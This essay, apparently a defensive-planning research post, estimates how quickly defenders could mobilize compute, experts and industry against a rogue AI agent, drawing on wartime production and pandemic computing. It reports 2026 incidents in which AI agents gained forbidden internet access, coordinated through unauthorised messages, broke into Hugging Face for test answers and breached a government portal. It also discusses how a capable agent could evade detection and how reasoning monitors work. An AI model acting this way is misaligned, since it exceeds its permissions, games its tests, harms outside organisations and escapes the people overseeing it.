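The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium redirected supercomputers to research on the virus. American government agencies, IBM, universities and national laboratories formed it in about a week, and the White House announced it on 22 March 2020. It began with 16 systems and a combined speed of 330 petaflops, which later grew to about 600. Scientists submitted proposals, and a panel reviewed them within days and matched each accepted project to a machine. The consortium supported about a hundred projects, including searches for drugs, models of the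 virus's structure and forecasts of its spread.

Neither effort produced a treatment that doctors could use in the first months of the pandemic. The first drug shown to reduce deaths was dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used for decades. A trial in British hospitals produced that evidence in June 2020. Both efforts gave scientists information they would otherwise have lacked, and drug development is slow for reasons that computing cannot remove. Still, Folding@home's hardware took about six weeks to reach its peak, while the antiviral effort it supported was unfinished after more than three years, so its conversion time was far longer than six weeks.

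A defence against a rogue agent might do better because more of the work is digital. If defenders use computers to search logs for traces of the agent, they can act on the results without first running a clinical trial.

### Money and what it can buy

People who compare a defender's wealth with an agent's often confuse stocks with flows. A stock is an amount at one moment, such as a company's cash or the value of its shares. A flow is an amount per unit of time, such as tax revenue or a yearly budget. Spending on AI chips and data centres is a flow, and it is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1 percent of the world's annual output, according to Epoch AI. Over a 26-week lag, that is about $500 billion, much of which companies have already promised to suppliers.

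The companies that spend this money have little left over. Combined capital spending by the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. To spend more on defence, they would have to cancel other projects, use savings or borrow. Their shares are worth far more than their yearly cash flow, but shareholders can turn them into cash only by selling, and a rush to sell during a crisis would lower the price.

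Governments can borrow more than any company, and during the pandemic they approved vast sums in emergency spending within weeks. Raising money is therefore unlikely to be the slowest part of a response, but obtaining the necessary goods may well be. Alderson's *Is the AI compute crunch here?* reports that the price of one common type of computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. Alderson concludes that until supplies improve, no amount of money will get some of the planned data centres running. This is too strong for any single buyer, since a rich enough one can outbid the rest, but the world as a whole will have no more memory until factories expand.

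When goods are scarce, a substitute can sometimes save time. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, needed copper coils for the large electromagnets that separated uranium, but copper was in short supply during the war. Its managers borrowed more than 14,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury and had it made into coils instead. A larger budget would not have solved the problem as quickly, because the project needed a conductive metal and the Treasury already had the silver.

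Defenders can use money fastest when what they need already exists and its owner is willing to sell. They can hire a security firm or take over a lease on running chips within days or weeks. A new chip factory could not be built in time to help a defence that has to work within six months.

### How quickly experts produced results in the 1940s

The MIT Radiation Laboratory is probably the best example of experts being redirected rapidly. In September 1940 a British mission brought the United States the cavity magnetron, a small generator of powerful microwaves that made compact, precise radar possible. American science officials decided in October to set up a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and it opened in November with a few dozen people, many of them nuclear physicists who had never worked on radar. By 1945 the laboratory employed nearly 4,000 people.

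On 4 January 1941, less than three months after the decision, a radar set on a rooftop at MIT picked up echoes from buildings across the river. Equipment that soldiers could use took longer. American bombers were using microwave radar to hunt submarines in 1942. The laboratory's radar for aiming anti-aircraft guns, one of its original projects, was first used in combat at Anzio in Italy in February 1944, more than three years after work began. Measuring the conversion time only up to the rooftop test would have severely underestimated it.

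The Manhattan Project was larger and slower. President Roosevelt approved an expanded effort on 9 October 1941, and the army took over in 1942. Physicists achieved the first controlled nuclear chain reaction on 2 December 1942, almost fourteen months after Roosevelt's decision. The workforce peaked at about 125,000 in mid-1944, most of them construction workers and plant operators. The first bomb test came 45 months after the decision, on 16 July 1945.

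The slower project had about thirty times as many people, so staff numbers do not explain the difference. The radar scientists began with a working magnetron, while their colleagues on the bomb had to invent ways of producing uranium-235 and plutonium in quantity and then build industrial sites to do it. How quickly extra staff could help defend against a rogue AI would likewise depend on whether the methods already exist. Security engineers from other companies could probably start revoking passwords and isolating machines within days, because they know how. If defenders first had to invent a reliable way of finding hidden copies of a model, adding many more engineers might not speed this up much.

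Where AI models are good enough, defenders can now redirect part of the world's expertise about as fast as its compute. Wartime laboratories needed physicists who took years to train, whereas a company can run as many copies of a skilled model as its chips allow. According to Epoch AI, the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was recently doubling about every month. In an experiment that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, without human help. Defenders could use the same ability to find flaws before attackers do.

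### Do computers convert faster than factories?

A data centre can switch from ranking advertisements to searching for intruders more easily than a car factory can switch to making tanks. The factory needs different machine tools, materials and skills, while the data centre can keep its chips, power supply and cooling, and its operators mainly have to load different software. The hardware side of this argument is sound, since Folding@home and the computing consortium both brought large amounts of compute to a new task within weeks. A company should be able to reassign its own research chips even sooner.

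However, the defender has to be able to trust the new software. If the rogue agent is a copy of a widely used model, other copies of that model may have the same faults, and a defender who runs a million of them could make the threat worse. Checking a model takes time, and an agent that has already entered the developer's systems may have tampered with the model. The model must also run on the available hardware. Google and Amazon design their own chips, and a program written for Nvidia's chips will not run on them without extra engineering work. Anthropic already uses chips from all three companies, so it could probably move its models between chips more easily than a developer that uses only one company's.

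Access rights are a second source of delay. A cloud company can technically switch off a customer's machines within minutes, but doing so may break a contract or interrupt a hospital's access to its records. Someone has to decide which customers to cut off, a step that isn't needed for chips already set aside for defence.

Skilled people still have to set the tasks and check the results. Folding@home, for example, ran short of prepared jobs because its compute grew more than twentyfold in a month while the number of scientists who could design simulations hardly changed. AI models can take over some of the supervision, but that again raises the question of whether those models can be trusted.

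Some work also resists division into parts that can run at the same time. Protein simulations divide well, and so does searching millions of computers for signs of an intruder. Training a large model divides badly over scattered machines, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 how strongly this limits the benefit of extra hardware. If a share *s* of the work cannot be divided and the defender has *k* times as much compute for the rest, the work speeds up by a factor of

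1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*).

Suppose a defensive task takes 100 days, including 5 days for steps that more compute cannot shorten, such as human testing and approval. With a thousand times as much compute, the task would take about 5.1 days. Adding even more compute could then save at most 0.1 days, while cutting these steps from five days to two would save three days.

Even finished software protects nobody until people install it. In the Firefox experiment, the model worked out what the flaws were from security fixes that developers had published, and built its attacks before the corrected versions reached users. Bogaart and colleagues note that such delays are also common in other browsers, phone operating systems and router software. Publishing a fix can therefore help attackers until users install it, and the delay matters more as attackers get faster at reading fixes.

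## Estimating the time to notice a rogue agent and decide on a response

Nobody has yet had to mobilize against a rogue agent, so estimates of detection time and decision time have to rely on smaller events and exercises. The closest real cases are two incidents in June and July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers. The agents did things that nobody had asked for and that OpenAI had tried to prevent. But most of them were still trying to finish tasks that OpenAI had set, so they were not rogue agents in the full sense.

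### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Some agents searched outside systems for the test answers and broke into Hugging Face in the process. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except the dates of the attack itself, which are Hugging Face's as reported by Fortune (2026).

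| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves the first unauthorised message for other agents |
| 26 May | An agent gains forbidden access to the internet |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees messages and forbidden internet access |
| 4 July | Heavy agent activity causes an outage of an internal service |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the service, and agents regain internet access |
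| 9 to 13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

The detection time depends on which event counts as the start of the threat. OpenAI's alert came ten days after the attack began, 54 days after an agent first reached the internet, and 68 days after the first message. The date of first internet access is probably the best starting point for estimating the mobilization lag, since the agents could have acted on outside systems from then on.

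Some people at OpenAI had seen warning signs within about two weeks of the first message. But the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance, so they had the service repaired and let the tests resume. The warning apparently never reached these leaders, a problem that a better detector would not have solved. In the surprise attacks that Betts studied, by contrast, leaders received warnings but did not believe them.

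A better detector would still have helped. OpenAI already had programs that read a model's written reasoning and flag misconduct, and it used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. The programs were therefore a latent resource on a small scale. OpenAI estimates that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring with knowledge of this incident.

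The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack before announcing it on 16 July. Its detection time was therefore at most seven days. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation, who said that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had been alerted.

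The agents were far from stealthy. They took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. This activity gave defenders many chances to notice the agents, but Hugging Face pointed out that it also gave them much more evidence to interpret.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

The Australian breach was quieter. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

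Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. The agent retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or kept access to the system.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days later. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the team found it while reviewing billions of past runs, a search the company began after the Hugging Face incident. Without that incident, the Medicare breach might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

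OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell the Australian government. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. It has since accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, and it apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Waiting for a full account is reasonable in an ordinary investigation, but it would be dangerous if an agent were growing in the meantime.

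The notice went to an inbox for security tips from the public. Services Australia's staff checked the inbox once a day and found the notice almost 36 hours after it arrived. They began testing the claim after the weekend and confirmed the flaw on 15 September, 88 days after the breach.

| Time from the start | Hugging Face (from 9 July) | Medicare portal (from 19 June) |
|---|---|---|
| Until the victim recognised the breach | at most 7 days | 84 to 88 days |
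| Until OpenAI recognised it | 11 days | at most 54 days |
| Until containment | attack over after 4 days; OpenAI began stopping the tests after 10 | repairs under way after 87 days |
| Until OpenAI notified the victim | 12 days | 83 days |

Containment means something different in the two cases. The Medicare agent seems to have left on its own, so nobody had to remove it, but anyone else could have found the flaw until Services Australia fixed it.

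An agent that doubled weekly would grow about threefold in 11 days and about 210-fold in 54 days. One that doubled monthly would grow less than fourfold in 54 days.

OpenAI could at least search its own records. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn that detection now depends mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. Models may also behave differently when developers test them. Anyone can run and modify a model with downloadable weights, often without a developer monitoring it. If such a model went rogue, no company might have the logs needed to find it, and its victims would probably be the first to notice.

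### Working out who is responsible

Recognising an attack is easier than working out who or what is behind it. If leaders won't order a response until they know, the time spent on attribution counts as decision time.

Hugging Face knew that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose, and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI did not know either. On 16 July it contacted Hugging Face to ask whether it had been affected by the attack, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login credentials that its investigation had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

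Attribution took 11 days from the start of the attack, and it depended on the agents' developer investigating its own systems and coming forward. A government that wanted to hide its involvement would not have come forward. An agent that had escaped from its developer's computers might leave no evidence on them.

Even a company's admission may not convince everyone. When Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese announced the Medicare breach, a journalist asked whether a state was behind it (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, transcript, 2026).

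*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on a RAND exercise that explored what attribution would mean in a far more serious attack. RAND ran four two-hour sessions over two months, starting in spring 2025. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security advisor. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the sessions, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest.

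In the first half of each session, a cyberattack had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were under way around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. The second half was set one week later, when the government had confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories, and they did not communicate or reveal their goals.

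The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed:

- If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war. They wanted a forceful response that would also pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists had launched it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
- If a rogue agent had launched it, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading.

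The United States could hardly mobilize against China and work closely with it at the same time. Attributing an attack wrongly could therefore do more harm than attributing it slowly, because it might make an enemy of the partner most needed for the defence. A capable agent would have an obvious reason to make its attack look like the work of a rival state.

The players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. These steps could begin while investigators were still trying to identify the attacker, when even a small increase in mobilized resources is valuable.

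The exercise cannot show how long attribution would take, because its designers decided in advance that the answer would arrive after a week. It also provides little evidence of how officials behave when a mistake could start a real war. Its best evidence is that different groups, including people who had held senior posts, faced the same conflict between responses.

### Authorising a response

A company can order a response on its own systems quickly. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, the day of the alert. It later paused some training of its newest models, moved staff to security and safety work, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. This shows that a developer can redirect some of its research capacity without waiting for a government.

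OpenAI has also shortened its decision time for the most serious alerts. It now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, and it plans to make some shutdowns fully automatic. This rule only helps on systems that OpenAI controls, so it could not have closed the hole in the Medicare portal.

The Australian government took longer to decide. Services Australia reported the breach to the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency, on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of it nine days after OpenAI's email, according to Information Age. Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny. On 24 September, 14 days after the email, Albanese announced a taskforce to review the incident.

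This is a poor guide to how the same government would treat an emergency. The portal held no sensitive personal data, as far as anyone knew, and officials wanted to check the facts before they alarmed the public. An attack that killed people would reach the prime minister within hours. But an agent that was still small might look much more like the Medicare breach than the attack in RAND's exercise, and it would be easiest to remove in those early weeks.

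Somani and colleagues report that companies' safety policies do not agree on when to escalate a risk, and that there are no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. This could lengthen these early delays, because officials who receive an ambiguous report must first argue about whether it is an emergency.

Even after officials agreed that there was an emergency, they would still argue about how to respond. Players in all four of RAND's sessions doubted that the United States could shut down vulnerable machines on a large scale. They did not know which systems were most at risk or which infrastructure to disconnect first, and they would have needed help from the companies that make and operate the machines, some of them abroad. They also worried about the social and economic damage their emergency measures would do.

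In the two sessions that discussed public messaging, players disagreed about what to ask of civilians. Some thought people might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment the country needed to recover. Players in one session added that the agent would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks, so the government might lack a trustworthy way to send orders.

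Many players thought an effective response to the rogue agent might be nearly impossible once it had spread so far. They wanted plans, backup systems and a private channel to China set up before the crisis, so that leaders would have fewer questions to settle after the attack began. A government that has to settle them all during a crisis could take much longer than a week. The United States took months or years to make some of its mobilization decisions between 1939 and 1943.

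### Last-resort options

Isolating a few data centres would not remove an agent that had already spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme measures: releasing a specialised AI to fight the rogue one, shutting down the global internet, and setting off a nuclear weapon at high altitude to produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that damages electronics. In principle, one country could carry them out alone and at short notice.

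How long each would take depends heavily on what the country had prepared. A missile can reach space within minutes, so the pulse would probably be the quickest to carry out once a leader had ordered it. A specialised AI could also act fast if it already existed, but building and testing one after the rogue agent appeared might take far too long.

Shutting down the internet is quick in a country with few providers. In January 2011, Egypt's government cut off most of the country's internet in under an hour. Doing the same worldwide would require the owners of many thousands of separately run networks to act, and some would refuse.

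All three options could do enormous damage. *How to kill a rogue AI*, an article about Vermeer's research, lists them in roughly ascending order of harm, starting with the specialised AI. One version of that option uses self-modifying programs that Vermeer calls "digital vermin". These programs could become an uncontrolled threat too, according to *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI*, a summary of his paper. The summary also describes a complete internet shutdown as nearly impossible without devastating economic consequences, and warns that the measures could provoke nuclear retaliation.

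The pulse has a partial precedent. According to 112.ua, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb about 250 miles above the Pacific in 1962, and the pulse put out streetlights in Hawaii, some 900 miles away. Modern societies depend on electronics far more than Hawaii did then.

These measures would also destroy or disable many of the defender's own latent resources. A pulse that disabled the agent's data centres would also disable hospitals, power systems and any nearby data centres that the defender was about to use. Shutting down the internet would cut off the agent but make it much harder for defenders to coordinate or install repairs.

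Such a measure would do so much damage that no responsible leader would order it without strong evidence that the agent existed, that it was as dangerous as advisers feared, and that milder steps had failed. The options that are quickest to carry out may therefore take the longest to decide on.

### Would a more capable agent be harder to notice?

One can object that the incidents of 2026 are weak evidence about the agents that would matter most. The agents in the Hugging Face attack filled a message board with remarks about what they were doing, and some of their activity was heavy enough to crash a service. They wanted test answers and had little reason to plan to stay hidden for long. An agent that understood how companies look for intruders could work slowly, imitate ordinary users and avoid setting off alarms.

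The objection is strong, and it is stronger still because the known cases probably make detection look faster than it is. People can measure detection times only for incidents that someone has detected. If other agents have broken into systems unnoticed, their detection times are still growing and no timeline includes them.

On the other hand, an agent has to acquire machines, money or influence before it can threaten the world's defences, and the people who lose them may notice. The July outage at OpenAI led to a security investigation within a day, and Hugging Face discovered an open attack within a week. In RAND's exercise, it was obvious without a detector that something had gone wrong in Los Angeles. An agent that hid well might have to grow more slowly, which would also give the defender more time.

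This reply is right about open attacks, but it is less reassuring than it seems. After the July outage, OpenAI's staff noticed the damage but did not understand that their agents were working together outside their limits. In RAND's exercise, the agents had already spread worldwide by the time the government identified them. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. If an agent grew quietly and attacked only when it was ready, the attack would be easy to notice, but noticing it then would help the defender least.

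A defender can still base planning figures on the known cases. For an open attack on a watchful victim, it seems reasonable to allow about a week for detection and another week for attribution and a decision, though the second week rests partly on RAND's assumption. For a quiet intrusion, the Australian case suggests about 14 weeks from the breach to the government's public response. Noticing and responding to a well-hidden agent could take longer, and the evidence sets no upper limit.

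If the total lag is 26 weeks, the faster case would leave 24 weeks to convert resources and the slower one 12. In the earlier worked example, an agent that doubled weekly matched the mobilized defence after 13.3 weeks. If that agent had started on the day of the Medicare breach, it would have matched the defence about four days before Albanese announced the taskforce.

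## Estimating conversion time from American industry in the world wars

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, it had the world's largest economy, but its army had no significant reserves of equipment or ammunition. By the time the war ended nineteen months later, the army had grown to more than four million men, but those who fought in France mostly used artillery, tanks and aircraft from British and French factories. Hacker (2025), in *Arsenal of Democracy*, estimates that American arms production would not have peaked until 1919 or 1920.

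Explosives were an exception because American companies had been selling them to Britain and France since before 1917. By 1918 the United States could make more gunpowder and TNT than the two combined. Factories that already made the right product helped in time, but most others were still buying tools when the fighting stopped.

The Second World War is a better basis for estimating conversion time because it lasted long enough for American industry to reach full output.

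### The 18-month plan and the educational orders

Between the wars, the army planned for a faster start. Its planners imagined a "mobilization day", after which a single agency would direct the economy, and they expected industry to need 18 months. In the spring of 1940, one senator complained that this was far too slow "when we are living in a period of wars being settled in 30 days".

The army also prepared individual companies. *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek 2026) reports that it surveyed 25,000 factories and identified about 10,000 as suitable for war work. From 1938 Congress let the army place educational orders, small contracts that taught a company to make an unfamiliar weapon. The company studied the design, suggested changes that would make mass production easier, and obtained the tools to test its methods. Officials calculated that about 85 percent of the money bought weapons and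 equipment, so the training cost little.

Winchester estimated that its educational order for the M1 rifle brought full production forward by a year. Army officials thought that production studies, which identified likely bottlenecks in advance, had saved at least three months. Both estimates come from people who had reason to favour the programme, and nobody could observe how long the same factory would have taken without an order. Still, Hacker reports that almost 300 companies benefited, and even six months would be a large saving for such small contracts.

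### Six agencies in under four years

President Roosevelt never declared a mobilization day. Most Americans opposed entering the war, he was seeking a third term in 1940, and he did not want to hand control of the economy to one administrator. He rejected the army's plan in 1939 and set up a succession of agencies instead.

| Created | Agency | What it did | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1939 | War Resources Board | reviewed the army's plan | any role beyond advice |
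| May 1940 | National Defense Advisory Commission | advised on contracts, factories and materials | a chairman, and power over companies and the armed services |
| January 1941 | Office of Production Management | set priorities for some materials | a single head, and control over military buying |
| August 1941 | Supply Priorities and Allocations Board | divided materials among military, allied and civilian users | the final word, since others could appeal to Roosevelt |
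| January 1942 | War Production Board | stopped civilian production and allocated materials | control over military buying, and the final word in disputes |
| May 1943 | Office of War Mobilization | settled disputes among all the others | little, since only Roosevelt could overrule it |

Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, considers it instructive that the United States took from August 1939 to May 1943 to set up an effective mobilization agency. That agency, the Office of War Mobilization, began with a staff of ten, while the War Production Board employed about 20,000 people. The smaller agency succeeded because Roosevelt supported the decisions of its director, James Byrnes, and refused to reopen them.

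The early system of priorities shows what happened without such authority. Officials rated urgent orders A-1, but so many orders received that rating that they added a higher one, A-1-A. When that also became too common, they introduced ten grades from A-1-A to A-1-J, and later an AA band above them all, before the system broke down. From 1943 the War Production Board instead gave each armed service a fixed quantity of scarce metals to distribute among its suppliers, which worked much better. Officials would probably have the same trouble with compute if they let every agency label its request "urgent".

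### How long it took

The table shows how output grew. The tank figures up to 1943 come from Wanek, and the aircraft figures and spending shares for 1939 and 1944 come from Gropman. The munitions index follows estimates that the economist Raymond Goldsmith published in 1946. The remaining figures are approximate and come from official statistics. Aircraft totals before 1942 include civilian planes.

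| Year | Tanks | Aircraft | All combat munitions (1944 = 100) | War spending as a share of national output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | almost none | 5,900 | 1 | under 2% |
| 1940 | 331 | 12,800 | 4 | 2% |
| 1941 | 4,052 | 26,300 | 11 | 11% |
| 1942 | 24,997 | 47,800 | 48 | 30% |
| 1943 | 29,497 | 85,900 | 90 | 40% |
| 1944 | 17,600 | 96,400 | 100 | 40% |

In June 1940 the army adopted a programme to equip 1.2 million men and build factories that could supply four million. Munitions output peaked in late 1943 and early 1944, about 40 months later and more than twice the 18 months planners had expected. Hacker puts the interval at roughly two and a half years, but the dates he gives, June 1940 and the autumn of 1943, are more than three years apart.

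Counting from January 1942, when the War Production Board gained real authority, gives about 22 months. This looks closer to the plan, but it leaves out a long head start, since the War Department had already completed 57 percent of its new plant construction when the United States entered the war. Planners made more accurate estimates once they compared military needs with the country's actual resources. In the autumn of 1941, they estimated industry would complete the army's programme in the spring of 1944, about 30 months later.

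A country can also have a usable defence before its industry reaches peak output. American troops landed in North Africa in November 1942, 29 months after the army adopted its programme. Even then, equipment was so scarce that planners chose a larger force with half its equipment over a small, fully equipped one.

In the earlier worked example, the agent needed 13.3 doublings to match the mobilized defence. If conversion took 29 months, an agent that doubled every two months would finish first, even if defenders noticed it and ordered a response immediately. If conversion took 40 months, an agent that doubled every three months would finish just in time.

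### Where the time went

Four causes account for most of the delay. They overlapped, so their durations do not add up to 40 months.

| Cause | When it mattered most | Indication of its size |
|---|---|---|
| Missing authority | June 1940 to January 1942 | 19 months before the government ended car production |
| Missing plants and machine tools | summer 1940 to summer 1942 | about 9 months to build a shell-loading plant, 6 to 12 months to get a machine tool |
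| Material shortages | 1942 and early 1943 | more than 10,000 tanks late in November 1942 |
| Design changes | the whole war | 338,000 hours of work for the first changes to one bomber |

The car industry shows most clearly how a lack of authority delayed conversion. It was the country's largest industry and had just recovered from the Depression, so its managers preferred to build cars. In 1940 they sold 3.7 million, and only 8 percent of their workforce had moved to defence work. In April 1941 William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors who jointly headed the Office of Production Management, persuaded them to cut car production by about a fifth from August. A rival agency then announced a 50 percent cut without consulting his staff, and after much argument Knudsen ordered a 43 percent cut.

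At its first meeting, in January 1942, the War Production Board ordered companies to stop making passenger cars once they had filled that month's quotas. By July about 95 percent of the car industry was doing war work, according to Wanek.

The government thus took 19 months to give the order, and the industry took about six to carry it out. Most of the 19 months counts as decision time in the terms used here, so conversion took less than the full 40 months. But it took longer than six months, because a factory that has switched to war work is not yet at full output.

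Machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts, were scarce because about 200 small companies made most of them. Many of them were afraid to expand in case orders stopped. Managers lengthened the wait by ordering tools only after they had signed the main contract for a weapon, and some kept idle tools that other factories needed. Ford had to design 8,128 new tools just to make aircraft engines. The government eventually bought a large stock of tools in advance and distributed them to contractors as they needed them.

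Poor forecasts contributed to shortages of materials. Before the war, military planners estimated that an army of four million would need 25,000 tons of copper in its first two years. The true figure was nearly a million tons, according to Gropman. Many new ammunition plants ran well below capacity in 1942 because they could not get enough copper. The late order to the car industry worsened the shortages, since carmakers had kept using steel and nickel that arms factories would soon need.

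Design changes are the hardest cause of delay to measure in months. The first version of the B-24 bomber that Ford built needed 372 changes, which took 48,000 hours of engineering and 290,000 hours of retooling. That is about 170 years of full-time work for one person, but a large company can divide such work among many people, and nobody recorded how many fewer aircraft Ford built because of the changes. Ford limited the disruption by building the existing model in fixed batches while it prepared the next version. Defenders who improve their software during an emergency could likewise keep a usable version running while they test its replacement.

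### Tanks

Between 1920 and 1935 the American army built 35 tanks, all with hand tools and to different designs. When German tanks overran France in 1940, the American army had 28 tanks ready for combat. It had placed only two educational orders for tanks, and Wanek finds that neither did much to prepare manufacturers.

The army first turned to locomotive makers for tanks. They understood heavy machinery but built only a few machines at a time. Knudsen wanted mass production, so he asked Chrysler to build them. He and Chrysler's president agreed to build a new factory, because tanks required a very different layout from cars and because Knudsen was still reluctant to cut car production.

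Builders started on the Detroit Tank Arsenal in September 1940 and finished it in April 1941. Chrysler needed 1,000 machine tools and 8,500 special fixtures before it could start making the M3 tank there. Chrysler had barely begun production when the army declared the M3 obsolete and replaced it with the M4 Sherman.

Despite these interruptions, tank output grew about twelvefold from 1940 to 1941, doubling every 3.3 months on average, and sixfold from 1941 to 1942, doubling every 4.6 months. A mobilizing defender can therefore grow exponentially too, at least from a very small start. An agent that doubled every month would still have grown much faster than American tank production, but one that doubled every six months would have grown more slowly.

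Growth then almost stopped. In November 1942 factories could not finish more than 10,000 tanks on time because they lacked steel tracks. In 1943 the sixteen tank plants could have made 7,705 tanks a month, but output peaked at about 4,000 because the army had reduced its orders. Four of the plants closed that year.

The tank programme took about seven months to build a factory and roughly two years to produce tanks in very large numbers. By the time the programme reached full capacity, the army needed only about half of that capacity. Planners who order capacity years ahead have to guess what threat they will face when the capacity is ready, and a defender facing an adaptable AI agent would probably guess less accurately than the army did.

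### Converted factories and new ones

Carmakers could build trucks and jeeps in their existing factories because these vehicles resemble cars. Other companies converted by making parts. International Silver, a Connecticut tableware maker, for example, switched to making bazooka components, bomb casings and shells.

Tanks and bombers often needed larger and stronger buildings. In October 1941, car companies planned to do 62 percent of their defence work in new government-funded factories and 38 percent in converted ones.

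Carmakers could perhaps have converted more of their capacity. Early estimates of how much the industry could convert ranged from 15 to 50 percent, and the carmakers' figures were at the low end. A Senate committee noted that they became more optimistic only after the government had made car production impossible. Wanek finds no direct evidence that the carmakers deliberately misled officials, but they had a clear financial reason to be pessimistic. Cloud companies would have a similar reason if a government asked them how much compute they could spare.

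Ammunition depended most on new plants, since few civilian factories could make military explosives or load them into shells. In July 1940 the United States could make only 12 tons of TNT a day. One wartime plant in West Virginia later averaged 125 tons a day at its peak. The army had 22 new ammunition facilities under construction by the end of 1940 and eventually built more than 60, for about $3 billion. Shell-loading plants took an average of nine months to build, whereas every British ordnance plant had taken at least a year.

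Managers and workers were easier to redirect than buildings. The army hired companies such as Quaker Oats and Procter & Gamble to run plants that filled bombs and shells. Most of these companies had never made munitions, and the army chose them mainly for their management and financial stability.

Some weapons needed both converted factories and government-owned plants. Car companies produced almost 90 percent of the bombs that American aircraft dropped, but many of them relied on government-owned plants for their explosives and final assembly. Converting the car factories sooner would have helped little if the explosives were not ready.

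The army chose to build new plants before it fully used its old ones. This reduced output in 1940 and 1941 but allowed far more from 1943 onwards. That was sensible for a country whose allies were holding off the enemy, but it could be disastrous for a defender facing a fast-growing agent.

The rush also produced far too much ammunition. The army later estimated that only half of the 21 million tons it had acquired went overseas, and that troops fired less than a quarter of what was shipped. Some excess was unavoidable because nobody could predict how quickly armies would use up shells, and a shortage would have been worse.

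### Was it a miracle?

The historian Arthur Herman attributes American output to "the miracle of mass production". Gropman rejects the word "miracle", pointing out that total industrial output rose by 25 percent between 1941 and 1945 but by 53 percent in peacetime, between 1921 and 1925.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. The government was already cutting war production by 1945, and if both periods end a year earlier, output grew more in the wartime period, by 45 percent against 38. The economy was also in a deep recession in 1921, which makes the growth that followed look stronger. More importantly, total output is a poor measure of conversion. A factory that switches from making a million dollars' worth of cars to making a million dollars' worth of tanks adds nothing to the total, even though mobilization requires that switch.

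Gropman's point about idle labour is stronger. The number of unemployed Americans fell from more than eight million in 1940 to fewer than 700,000 in 1944. National output grew by 52 percent between 1939 and 1944, while the share that went to war rose from under 2 percent to 40 percent. If output in 1939 was 100, war production grew from about 2 to 61, and everything else shrank only from 98 to 91. Almost nine tenths of the increase in war production came from growth in total output, and consumer spending rose.

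AI compute has no comparable idle reserve, so a defender would have to take most of what it needed from existing users.

Hacker adds that American factories had time to expand and were safe from attack. War broke out in Europe 27 months before the attack on Pearl Harbor, and Britain and the Soviet Union did most of the fighting against Germany while American factories expanded. British and French orders also gave the aircraft industry an early start. In 1938 these orders were five times as large as those of the American forces, and manufacturers still needed about two years to fill them. Two oceans protected the factories from bombing. A defender facing a rogue agent may have neither the time to expand production nor factories that are safe from attack.

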